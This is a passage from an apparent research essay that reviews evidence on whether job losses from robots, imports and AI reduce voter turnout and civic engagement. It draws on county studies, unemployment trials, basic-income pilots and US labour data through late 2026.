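The belief was also far from absolute. About nine in ten people who read about machines wanted the government to act, for example by helping the workers or taxing the technology. On average, people slightly disagreed that society could do nothing to prevent job losses from technology. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 3,500 Americans, who wanted political leaders to intervene against layoffs from both automation and offshoring. Only offshoring made them more likely to want a leader who would use force or ignore the rules. Automation seems to make people want help without the same anger, which could make it harder for a politician to mobilize them around it.

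Politicians have made little effort to turn automation into a political issue. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) counted 29 tweets by Donald Trump up to April 2020 that used the words "automation", "robot" or "technology", and at least 528 that used "trade" or "tariff". In an experiment by Aytaç, Rau and Stokes, unemployed people became more willing to vote after reading a passage that blamed politicians for unemployment. This kind of blame is easier to assign for imports than for automation, because politicians can point to a foreign competitor and a government that signed the trade agreement.

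In the 2008 and 2016 presidential elections, campaigns spent about $1.31 less per household on television advertisements in areas with one standard deviation more exposure to robots, but ran about 89 more advertisements there that mentioned jobs together with China or trade. IFOW's *Automation, digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the workplace*, which summarizes a review by Gallego and Kurer, suggests that voters may blame the wrong cause for economic change and support policies that do not address the problem.

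Campaigns may have spent less because they expected fewer people to vote, or fewer people may have voted because campaigns ignored them. Lower spending by itself seems to explain little of the fall in turnout. Chugunova and colleagues estimated that each extra dollar of advertising per household was associated with 0.07 percentage points higher turnout, so $1.31 less would correspond to a fall of only about 0.1 points. They had already controlled for advertising when they estimated the half-point fall.

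*When Job Losses Feel Inevitable, Voters Stay Home* (2026), a summary of the study's published version by its research network, includes the researchers' caution that people may think government cannot help because so few parties offer policies on automation. If people then stop voting, parties have even less reason to offer any. Tariffs could make the problem worse if workers worried about imports vote and win them, because firms that can no longer save money by buying abroad may buy more machines instead.

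### Different jobs and different places

Other explanations also fit the county results. The employment figures show that imports reduced employment in manufacturing, whereas the losses linked to robots were outside it, perhaps in shops and services that depended on factory wages. Chugunova and colleagues doubt that this difference in who lost jobs explains the difference in turnout, because workers outside manufacturing would have to account for all of the decline. Their own employment estimates for 2000 to 2016 make the explanation more plausible than the researchers suggest. Many people who work in shops and restaurants are young, and the panel studies found that unemployment reduces turnout most among the young.

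Migration could also explain lower turnout in areas exposed to robots. Faber, Sarto and Tabellini found that robots reduced the population of exposed areas while Chinese imports did not. If people who move for work are more likely to vote, robots could lower local turnout without discouraging anyone from voting. Chugunova and colleagues allowed for net migration, using addresses from tax returns, and the effect of robots remained. But net migration is only the difference between arrivals and departures. If 1,000 regular voters leave a county and 1,000 people who rarely vote arrive, net migration is zero and turnout falls.

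General hardship is a weaker explanation, because imports reduced household income at least as much as robots did. In a master's thesis, *Recessions and Registrations*, Hurly (2026) also found that mass layoffs and local recessions in the United States had little effect on voter registration. This is only indirect evidence about turnout, since people can stay registered for years after they stop voting.

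### Weaker unions

Unions register voters, explain political issues to them and get them to the polls, whether or not they are members. If robots weaken unions, turnout could fall even among people who remain hopeful. The instrumental variable accounts for union decline with other causes, such as new laws, but it does not rule out this explanation, because any decline that robots caused would be part of the estimated effect. Chugunova and colleagues did not test whether robots reduced turnout by weakening unions.

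*Unions and robots* (Balcázar, 2022) used European robot adoption as an instrument to study American congressional districts from 2004 to 2014. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the number of union members by 2.6 per cent, or about 700 people. Campaign donations from workers also fell. Members of Congress became 1.3 points less likely to vote the way unions wanted, according to the paper's introduction, or 2 points less likely, according to its abstract.

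Balcázar explains the effect on Congress mainly by falling union membership rather than job loss, and the explanation does not depend on despair. When machines can keep a factory running, a strike costs the employer less, so a union has less bargaining power and workers have less reason to join. Skilled workers whom the machines make more productive have a further reason not to join, because unions narrow the pay gap between them and other workers. In Balcázar's analysis, the effect remained after allowing for lower employment but not after allowing for lower union membership. On this account, workers lose influence because their unions shrink, even though each worker's decision not to join may be sensible.

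The decline in membership is probably too small to explain all of the fall in turnout. With about 196 million adult citizens in 2000 and 435 congressional districts, the United States had about 450,000 adult citizens per district. One more robot per thousand workers lowers turnout by about 1 point, or 4,500 votes per district, so each of the 700 lost union members would have to account for more than six lost votes. This is possible, because unions also mobilize non-members, but it seems unlikely. The explanation also fits poorly with the effects of imports, which eliminated many more manufacturing jobs than robots did and presumably weakened unions too, but did not clearly lower turnout.

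In Western Europe, automation lowered union membership mainly by moving jobs out of industries with strong unions, according to a thesis by Agnolin. Agnolin also reports that fewer people from automatable occupations ran for office in exposed parts of the United States. In Brazil, by contrast, workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs became more likely to run. Even if turnout barely changes, an area could lose the candidates who know what automation is like for the workers affected.

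### Machine tools and confidence in institutions

Computers began taking over work from skilled machinists long before industrial robots became common. In *The Political Fallout of Machine Tool Automation in the Mid-20th-Century United States*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2024) studied computer-controlled tools for cutting and shaping metal, which spread through American factories from the 1970s. They found that workers in industries more exposed to these tools had less confidence in American institutions and identified less with the Democratic party.

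In a draft of the chapter, Boustan and colleagues measured confidence in 12 institutions, including Congress, the press, large companies and organized labour. Workers with 10 points more exposure, about the difference between the most and least affected metal industries, had 3.6 points less confidence. Only 9 per cent of adults had worked in metal manufacturing, so these tools would explain about 3 per cent of the national decline in confidence. The people surveyed still worked in these industries, which suggests that automation can affect the attitudes of workers it has not displaced. But low confidence in Congress does not imply withdrawal, because it is also a reason to vote against its members.

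The results on voting are much less dependable. The draft reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered turnout by 12.6 points outside the South and shifted voters to the Republicans and third parties in the South. Its explanation is that angry southern voters had an attractive party to move to, while those elsewhere did not and stayed home. But the abstract of the published chapter places the fall in participation in the South. The draft also found no significant effect on national turnout.

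This effect deserves little weight because it moves from one half of the country to the other between versions. A fall of 12.6 points would be about two-thirds of the usual gap between presidential and midterm elections, which is hard to believe for a technology that mainly affected one industry. The comparison also spans about thirty years, from the 1964–1972 elections to the 1992–2000 elections, and a lot else changed in that time. For example, *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South* links the South's shift toward the Republicans in the 1990s to the North American Free Trade Agreement.

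### Automation risk among European workers

European survey data provide a closer test of whether hopelessness links automation to withdrawal. In *Engaged Robots, and Disengaged Workers*, González-Rostani (2022) used surveys from 23 countries between 2002 and 2018 and an existing estimate of how easily computers could take over each occupation. Workers more exposed to automation were about 7 percentage points less likely to feel close to a political party, 6 points less likely to have voted and 2 points less likely to have protested.

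González-Rostani then tested whether frustration with one's own economic situation and hopelessness about the future of work and society could explain the link between automation risk and disengagement. Both statistically explained part of it. This is some of the most direct support for the claim that demoralization leads to withdrawal, and most of the people studied still had jobs.

But each person answered a survey only once, and the occupations differ in many ways besides automation risk. Supervisors of firefighters are at the low-risk end and telemarketers are at the high-risk end. Supervisors may be more involved in politics because they have more authority at work, more practice at running meetings or a secure public job. People who are pessimistic about society may also be less likely to become supervisors. The surveys cannot show whether hopelessness came before or after disengagement,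 or whether both had a common cause.

The link was weaker among people with higher incomes and in countries with strong unions. Both findings fit the resource theory of Verba, Schlozman and Brady at least as well as they fit demoralization. The published version, *Engaged robots, disengaged workers* (Gonzalez-Rostani 2024), again finds that exposed workers are less likely to feel close to a party. It appears to use a different international survey, so the pattern is less likely to result from one particular set of questions.

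### Overdoses and suicides where factories closed

Turnout is a poor measure of hope, so researchers have also looked at deaths. In a 2020 study, Atheendar Venkataramani and colleagues examined 112 American counties in areas with large car assembly plants. A plant closed in 29 of these counties between 1999 and 2016. Five years after a closure, opioid overdose deaths among working-age adults were 8.6 per 100,000 people higher than if they had followed the trend in counties where the plants stayed open, an increase of about 85 per cent. Young white men had the largest rise.

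Imports had similar effects. In *Trade Liberalization and Mortality* (2020), Justin Pierce and Peter Schott studied the US decision in 2000 to make low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. Counties whose industries were more exposed to this change later had more deaths from suicide and drug overdoses, especially among white people.

Anne Case and Angus Deaton call deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol "deaths of despair". As Boustan and colleagues note, Case and Deaton attribute much of the rise in these deaths to worsening opportunities for less educated workers, but other researchers question how strong the connection is. In *Deaths of Despair or Drug Problems?* (2018), Christopher Ruhm estimated that changes in local economic conditions explained less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths. He put more emphasis on the supply of drugs, which grew as doctors prescribed more opioids and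 illegal fentanyl later spread.

Both sides could be partly right. A plant closure may make people more likely to take opioids, and how many of them die depends on which drugs are available. Case and Deaton are also concerned with the decades-long decline of working-class life, which Ruhm's comparison of medium-term changes between counties may not capture. For the withdrawal claim, the closures are good evidence that losing a major employer can seriously harm a community, but weaker evidence about how many people lose hope, because overdose deaths are rare and depend heavily on the drug supply.

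The deaths themselves are far too few to change turnout. They rose by 8.6 per 100,000 people, while a half-point fall in turnout is 500 votes per 100,000 adult citizens. Addiction and grief affect more people, but these studies did not measure whether those people voted.

The results for imports are especially hard to reconcile with the withdrawal claim. Chinese competition made American counties poorer and increased deaths from suicide and overdoses, but it did not clearly reduce turnout. Robots also seem to have increased such deaths, according to a 2022 study by Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Venkataramani, so the two shocks may have caused similar despair. If so, despair alone cannot explain why turnout fell with robots but not clearly with imports. The people who despaired and the people who voted may also have been different residents of the same county, and county figures do not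 distinguish between them.

### Votes for the radical right

Many voters exposed to automation have turned to radical parties instead of giving up on politics. In Western Europe, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that people with greater exposure to robots were less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy, according to Inkstick Media's *Italian Job Part II* (2022). Exposure also increased support for the radical right, and raised support for the radical left a third as much. The researchers argue that the radical right benefits because it combines economic protection with the promise of restoring an earlier way of life.

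These voters are dissatisfied with democracy but still take part in it, so they have not withdrawn. Whether their participation protects oversight depends on what their parties do in office. Their voting also shows that people can respond politically to automation even when they misidentify the cause, for example by supporting tighter limits on immigration.

The effect on elections can be large. Bekhtiar (2025) attributes about a third of the rise of the Austrian far right between 1995 and 2019 to the decline of manufacturing, with trade and automation contributing about equally. In *Political machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won the 2016 presidential election if robot adoption had been 2 per cent lower between 2011 and 2015. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided that election, so even a small shift in votes could have changed the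 result.

A party's share of the vote can also rise because supporters of other parties stay at home. If 10 of 100 voters choose a radical party and 20 supporters of other parties then stop voting, the radical party still has 10 votes, but its share rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. González-Rostani suggests that something like this may explain part of the growth of populism. Withdrawal and radicalization could then occur in the same region at the same time, and the withdrawal would look like radicalization to anyone who saw only the election results.

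People may also move between disengaging and voting for the radical right. In the published version, Gonzalez-Rostani calls disengaged workers "the reservoir for radical right parties". If that is right, many of them would vote again for a party that appealed to them. To find out, researchers would need to track the same workers' turnout and party choice over several elections.

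## Trials that gave people money or work

People who lose a job lose their pay and their role together, so researchers who follow the unemployed can rarely tell which loss does the harm. Price, Choi and Vinokur traced much of the distress to financial strain, while Jahoda emphasized the loss of routine, company and purpose. A trial can separate these effects by randomly assigning people to receive either money or work.

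Four trials are especially relevant. Researchers in a refugee camp in Bangladesh and a town in Austria offered people work and measured how they felt. Researchers in the United States and Finland studied cash payments and checked who voted. None of the four tested whether giving people work makes them more active citizens, which is the evidence most needed to assess the withdrawal claim.

### Paid work against the same amount of cash

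Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh are not allowed to take formal jobs, and restrictions on movement keep many from informal work in nearby towns. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly divided 745 refugees aged 18 to 45 into three groups. One group was given paid work on a survey, the second received weekly cash of equal value without working, and the third got neither.

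Because the first two groups received the same amount, any difference between them comes from the work. Hussam and colleagues found that work improved psychosocial well-being substantially more than cash did. Of those who had worked, 66 per cent were willing to keep working for a while without pay. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that cash alone did not improve well-being, although the weekly payment was more than twice what recipients had in savings. Men gained most of the benefit from working.

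This trial is the clearest evidence that a job provides something money does not. It may overstate what a job would add elsewhere, because people in the camp had few other ways to fill a day, while a jobless adult in Lyon or Ohio can take a course or coach a football team. The trial took place in 2019–2020 (Innovations for Poverty Action, *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps*) and was too short to show whether the work would still have improved people's mood after several years.

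But the camp resembles a heavily automated economy more than the other three settings do in one way, because many of the participants' neighbours had no work either. In Clark's British data, unemployment seemed to hurt less where it was common. The camp results do not contradict that, but they show that people can value a job highly even where joblessness is common. The results cannot show whether people who feel better also become more politically active, since the refugees had no vote in Bangladesh.

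### Guaranteed jobs in Marienthal

The Austrian trial took place in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, where Jahoda's team had studied unemployment ninety years earlier. From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner helped design the trial and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025).

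The first 62 participants had been unemployed for an average of about four and a half of the previous ten years. Kasy and Lehner matched them in pairs by age, sex, education, health and similar characteristics, then randomly assigned one member of each pair to start four months before the other. After about eight weeks of training, participants received help to find a subsidized job with an ordinary employer. Those who did not find one could join a new social enterprise that did carpentry, tailoring, gardening and renovation. Full-time pay was the minimum under Austria's collective agreements, around €1,500 a month. Participants could refuse a job without penalty, but nobody who received an offer after the training did so.

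In February 2021 the early group had started work and the late group had just begun training. The table shows their average scores on scales from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last column gives the probability of seeing a gain at least that large if the programme had no effect.

| Outcome | Late group, in training | Early group, in work | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of work, combined index | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.1% |
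| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.3% |
| Recognition from friends | 0.62 | 0.75 | 3% |
| Having enough to do | 0.56 | 0.67 | 6% |
| Sense of collective purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 16% |
| General well-being | 0.58 | 0.73 | 3% |
| Social inclusion | 0.52 | 0.76 | 8% |
| Freedom from symptoms of depression | 0.64 | 0.69 | 31% |
| Trust in other people | 0.45 | 0.48 | 33% |
| Social status | 0.60 | 0.59 | 61% |

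The combined index averages Jahoda's five latent benefits and a sixth item, financial strain. Average income was €1,280 a month in the early group and €888 in the late group, and the easing of financial strain accounts for a little under a third of the gain in the index. The five latent benefits rose by about 0.09 on average, so the job brought more than money, but the gains were uneven across the five. The "recognition" questions are about whether friends value one's company. The questions on collective purpose, such as whether one feels a valuable part of society, are closer to the feeling of no longer counting, but the gain on these was small enough to be chance.

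The largest estimated gain was in social inclusion, but it was also one of the least certain, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.15 to a rise of 0.63. A year later, participants scored only 0.07 higher than similar unemployed people in three nearby towns, a difference that could also be due to chance. The trial therefore does not establish that a guaranteed job made people feel more included.

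Participants' physical health, anxiety, depression and trust in others did not clearly change, nor did the number of people they talked to about work. Kasy and Lehner had expected no quick effect on physical health or on preferences such as trust, and they take the result as a sign that participants were not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Only about 20 people in each group answered the questions on depression, so the data are compatible with anything from an improvement of 0.19 to a deterioration of 0.10.

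People in the late group already placed themselves higher on the social ladder than unemployed people in the comparison towns before they started work, which explains the lack of any difference in social status. They were in training and knew that a job was coming. If that is why they placed themselves higher, part of the harm of long unemployment comes from expecting it to continue, as learned helplessness theory would also suggest.

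Unlike Hussam and colleagues, Kasy and Lehner had no group that received the same income without a job, so they could not separate the effects of money and work. They argue that an extra €390 a month is unlikely to explain such large effects. Their second survey, in February 2022, supports this argument. By then participants reported only about €136 a month more income than unemployed people in the comparison towns, yet they scored 0.13 higher on the combined index, a slightly larger difference than in the first comparison. But fewer than a third of the people approached in those towns answered that survey, and people had not been randomly assigned to towns.

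### A thousand dollars a month

Trials of cash payments are much more common than trials of job guarantees. Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 guaranteed-income pilots that started in the United States between 2017 and 2025, including 35 randomized trials with published results. OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, ran one of the most ambitious pilots, which lasted from 2020 to 2023 according to The 19th (2024). The University of Toronto Department of Economics, where one of the lead researchers works, traces the project to Altman's view that people who lose their jobs to AI may need a basic income.

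OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes a trial that gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Nonprofit organizations provided the money, so recipients had no reason to thank or blame a government for it. The researchers used official records of voter registration and turnout, surveys, and five rounds of interviews.

*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial that gave people an extra $12,000 a year. It found no effect on political participation, political engagement, trust in government or support for democracy. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones. If income itself caused that gap, the payments should have raised turnout noticeably, but the trial was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the gap would predict.

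Almost all recipients said the money had not changed how much they took part in politics. This is a serious problem for the part of Verba, Schlozman and Brady's resource theory that says money helps people participate, and it casts doubt on Adman's finding that low income helps to explain why unemployed Swedes vote less. It does not count against the theory's other parts, because the payments did not supply civic skills or colleagues who invite people to meetings. One recipient told the interviewers that she had started going to political events after becoming friends with a politically active person at a clinic where both volunteered.

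Some people interviewed had also withdrawn for reasons that have little to do with jobs. In both groups, people who avoided politics most often mentioned its hostility, their disillusionment, or a lack of mental energy or knowledge. "I don't deal with the outside world like that anymore," one recipient said, explaining that personal peace mattered more. If people with and without the money gave the same reasons, replacing lost wages would probably not bring them back to politics.

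The results for morale were hardly better. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper, found that recipients felt less stressed at first but that their mental health was no better than the comparison group's after the first year. Broockman and colleagues also report some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important for individuals and society. This counts somewhat against the hope that a basic income would weaken the norm that adults should have a job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that much of the harm of unemployment comes from failing to live up to this norm.

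The trial enrolled people because they were poor, not because they had lost a job, and many of them still had work. Its results are therefore stronger evidence about what extra money does for people on low incomes than about what it does for people who have lost both their wage and their occupation.

### The same benefit with fewer conditions

The Finnish government changed the conditions on people's unemployment benefits but kept the amount roughly the same. In January 2017 it randomly selected 2,000 people from about 175,000 who were aged 25 to 58 and on the minimum unemployment benefit. For two years they received €560 a month, roughly what the benefit paid after tax, and they could keep it if they found a job or stopped looking for one. The others stayed on the ordinary benefit and risked losing it if they did not look for work. Participation was compulsory, so people who favoured basic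 income could not volunteer for the trial.

Only recipients who found work ended up with more money than they would have had without the trial. Many recipients still had to look for a job because they claimed other benefits, such as child supplements, that required it. The trial therefore mainly tested the effect of the state making fewer demands.

Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale suggested that people who get money whatever they do might become passive about getting it. The Finnish recipients showed little sign of this. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) summarises earlier evaluations, reporting that 65 per cent of recipients still drew up an employment plan with a caseworker in the first year, compared with 70 per cent of non-recipients. Employment did not change in the first year and may have risen slightly in the second.

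In a telephone survey in the last three months of 2018, recipients' trust in parliament and in other people was about 0.17 standard deviations higher than the comparison group's. Their stress was 0.22 standard deviations lower, and their confidence that they had been able to influence social issues, a measure close to political efficacy, was 0.23 higher. But only 28 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the comparison group took part, and people who were pleased with the payment may have been more likely to respond. Hirvonen and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the wider population. Among people with a moderate likelihood of voting, the gains in trust in parliament and politicians remained, but the differences in confidence and stress were no longer statistically significant.

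The voting records are better evidence because they do not depend on who answers a survey. They cover 655 recipients and about 54,000 others in the municipal elections of April 2017, four months after the first payment. Turnout was 36 per cent in the comparison group and 2.9 percentage points higher among recipients. The margin of error puts the difference between about −0.2 and 6.0 points, so the result is encouraging but could still be due to chance.

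Hirvonen and colleagues then ranked people by how likely they were to vote, given their age, education, income and similar characteristics:

| Likelihood of voting | Comparison group's turnout, 2017 | Effect in 2017 | Effect in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 20% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Middle half | 35% | 6.5 points higher | 4.9 points higher |
| Highest quarter | 54% | No clear effect | No clear effect |

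The 2019 figures are for a parliamentary election held after the payments had stopped. By the 2021 municipal elections, the estimate for the middle half had fallen to 3.3 points and could have been due to chance. A larger effect in the middle half makes sense, since turnout campaigns also tend to work best on occasional voters. But the payments had no measurable effect on turnout among the people least likely to vote, whom a demoralized population would most resemble.

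Turnout rose by 5.4 percentage points among recipients who stayed unemployed for more than nine months of 2017. It did not clearly change among those who had work for that long, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Resource theory predicts the largest rise among recipients who found work, because they kept the payment on top of their wages. Hirvonen and colleagues suggest that the recipients felt better treated by the state, which raised their trust and their belief that politicians listen to people like them.

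That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. The survey took place about eighteen months after the 2017 election, and the researchers could not link people's answers to their voting records, so nobody knows whether trust rose before turnout did. Recipients also knew from an official letter that they were in a much-discussed national experiment. Being singled out may have made some of them feel noticed, and that effect would disappear if everyone in the country received the same payment.

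### Income, role and the treatment of claimants

Together, the trials make it unlikely that money alone would prevent demoralization. Cash did not improve the refugees' well-being, and in the United States its effect on people's state of mind soon faded. The Finnish recipients reported less stress, but most had no extra money, so the relief probably came from facing fewer demands.

However, none of these trials compared an adequate income with destitution. The Finnish comparison group had unemployment benefits, and the American comparison groups had whatever they already earned or claimed. In Marienthal in the 1930s, by contrast, the apathetic families were also the poorest. A basic income could prevent the despair that comes with hunger and debt but still do little for people who miss being useful. Price and colleagues' finding about financial strain and Hussam and colleagues' finding about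 work could both be right, for people at different levels of hardship.

The evidence on participation also suggests that money is not the main influence. A large payment from charities did not change American turnout, while a Finnish payment that left most people no richer may have raised it. OpenResearch suggests that when government payments affect politics, it is because people credit the government for them. If so, civic life in an economy with few jobs would depend on how officials treat the people who rely on them. A basic income that came with inspections and sanctions might leave people more withdrawn than one without, even if both paid the same. The two trials do not prove this, because the average effect in Finland could be close to zero and the countries differ in many other ways, including how much shame people attach to claiming benefits.

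Neither trial produced anything like the "full-time activists" Duvenaud expects, but both were poor tests of that prediction because recipients had little to gain from lobbying. The American money did not come from the state, and it soon became clear that the Finnish scheme would end after two years. People who depended on government budgets for their entire income, for life, would have far more reason to organize.

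### Whether created jobs can replace ordinary ones

The Austrian trial suggests that specially created jobs can restore much of what people lose when they lose a job, at least for those who have been unemployed for years. The programme tried to make the work useful and suit it to each person. One participant, a 60-year-old with several degrees, had sent out more than 600 applications in three years before he began cataloguing Marienthal's history for the local museum. A separate interview study, which Kasy and Lehner summarize, concluded that the benefits depended on offering people purposeful work suited to their health and circumstances.

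Useful work could become harder to provide as machines improve. Residents wanted the furniture repaired and the gardens tended, and nobody else was doing it. If a machine could catalogue the museum's papers in an afternoon, a person given that job might feel they were just being kept occupied. The refugees' willingness to work unpaid shows that people can value a job without its wage, but it doesn't show that they would value a job they knew to be pointless. Some work, such as visiting the elderly or coaching children, would still be useful because people prefer a human to do it, though no trial has measured how many people could make a living from it.

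The programme would also cost more in an economy with few ordinary jobs for participants to move into. Over the whole programme, the employment service spent €1,092 a month on each participant, against €850 on a similar unemployed person elsewhere. The difference was largest early on and shrank as participants moved into ordinary jobs and stopped claiming benefits.

### Short trials in a working society

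The participants in the American, Finnish and Austrian trials lived among people who mostly had jobs, and their unions, parties and local papers still functioned. A trial of 2,000 people in a country of 5.5 million cannot show what happens to a town when most of its adults stop working, or whether a party would still campaign there. None of the trials took work away from people who had it. Giving a job to someone who has been unemployed for years may have a different effect from taking one away from a 45-year-old accountant.

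The payments were also temporary, and people may treat three years of money as a windfall rather than a way of life. Longer-lasting payments offer some evidence on this. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) studied unconditional payments of casino profits to Native American families. Hirvonen and colleagues put these payments at about $4,700 a year. The money did not change whether parents voted, however poor they had been, but children from the poorer families were more likely to vote as adults.

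The panel studies found that unemployment reduces turnout most among the young, so a steady family income might protect the generation most at risk. But the children whose families received this income grew up where adults could still find jobs. Their results don't show whether the same money would help children who saw no adults at work and expected no jobs themselves.

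## Surveys, experiments and labour data on AI so far

Studies of robots, imports and plant closures provide only indirect evidence about AI. Researchers now have direct evidence, but it dates from when few people had lost a job to AI, so much of it concerns what people expect to happen.

### Jobs lost to AI by late 2026

Unemployment in the United States fell during 2026. The table's figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly release, *The Employment Situation* (2026).

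| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployed people | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| People with jobs | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| People neither working nor looking for work | 103.1 million | 105.3 million |

The number of people with jobs barely changed, so the rate fell because fewer people were looking for work. Some of the extra 2.2 million people outside the labour force may have given up. But the Bureau counted only 328,000 "discouraged workers", who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe none is available for them. This measure leaves out anyone who last looked for work more than a year ago, so it would miss people who gave up long ago.

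Few employers say they are cutting jobs because of AI. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total for the first eleven months of 2026 at 692,510, 41 per cent lower than a year earlier. Employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts, or 21 per cent, to AI, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese news item on the firm's figures. The cuts attributed to AI amount to fewer than one in a thousand American jobs, although they are up 160 per cent on the same months of 2025.

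The count could be wrong in either direction. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway because of weak sales. Another may use AI instead of replacing people who leave, which is not counted as a job cut. Announced cuts can also take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble's plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent runs until 2030.

The monthly figures also vary a lot, with AI-related cuts more than 16 times as high in November as in October. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer goods makers and insurers have joined technology companies in citing AI. If that continues, displacement may spread to more occupations, but one month of data is too little to establish a trend.

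### Fewer first jobs

AI may be reducing hiring more than it is causing dismissals. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The researchers who made the estimate say the gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer people, rather than from layoffs. They also say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

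Barış Kaymak, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially among young workers. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but were not losing their jobs any faster.

The largest estimates concern people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found that by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide displacement. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that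 initial employment was 5 percentage points lower and initial earnings 13 per cent lower for graduates with the most exposed degrees, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

Young people's civic habits are most at risk, since the British and Swedish panel studies found that unemployment reduces turnout mainly among the young. CIO Dive reports an analysis by William Rodgers and Alice Kassens in which the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025. Most of the fall showed up as higher unemployment, which means that these young people were still looking for work. This suggests that young people as a group are not demoralized so far, though it does not show that they are also voting or joining organizations.

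Long spells of unemployment are a reason for concern because, in Soral and colleagues' Polish survey, people who had been unemployed for longer felt less control over their lives and were less willing to protest. In November 2026, 28 per cent of unemployed Americans had been out of work for at least 27 weeks. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that this group makes up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic at most ages and levels of education, and that university graduates are losing some of their protection from long-term unemployment.

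### Why the estimates differ

Other studies find little or no effect. The think tank EIG (2025) sorted American workers into five groups by exposure to AI. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group, but it rose faster in the least exposed group. This appears to contradict Kaymak's more recent analysis. EIG notes that the groups differ in education, so a weak job market for people without degrees could hide an effect of AI on graduates.

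Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the summer of 2026, when they thought an effect on new graduates might first become visible. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use and employment in October.

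The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now manages a shop is employed, though not in an occupation exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would record a fall in exposed employment, while Fairlie and Wu would find no change in unemployment. The Census Bureau's finding about lower-paying sectors suggests that graduates end up in this position fairly often.

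Comparing exposed occupations with others can also exaggerate the loss. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and 10 move from the first group to the second, leaving 90 and 110. Exposed employment has fallen by 10 per cent and nobody is out of work, but it is now 18 per cent lower than employment in other jobs (90 ÷ 110 = 0.82). The exaggeration is smaller when the other occupations employ many more people.

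The starting date also matters because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, so a comparison that starts at the peak will show a larger fall than one that starts earlier. Researchers also disagree about which jobs are exposed. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that existing models differ widely in which occupations and sectors they forecast to be vulnerable, so one study may count accountants as exposed while another does not.

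A serious problem for young workers can have little effect on national figures. According to the Dallas Fed, the share of employed young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell from 16.4 per cent in November 2022 to 15.5 per cent in September 2025. Because people aged 20 to 24 make up only about 9 per cent of the labour force, this decline explains little of the rise in overall unemployment over that period.

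The evidence fits a moderate fall in hiring for some entry-level jobs, with AI as one of several causes, but not mass displacement. The withdrawal claim begins with mass job loss, which has not happened so far, so the absence of mass withdrawal among Americans is not evidence against the claim.

The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* points out that the weak job market for young people is real whether or not AI caused it. The cause makes no difference to someone's finances, but it may affect their politics, because Chugunova, Keller and Samila found that Americans see layoffs as more inevitable when machines cause them.

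### What people expect and what they would miss

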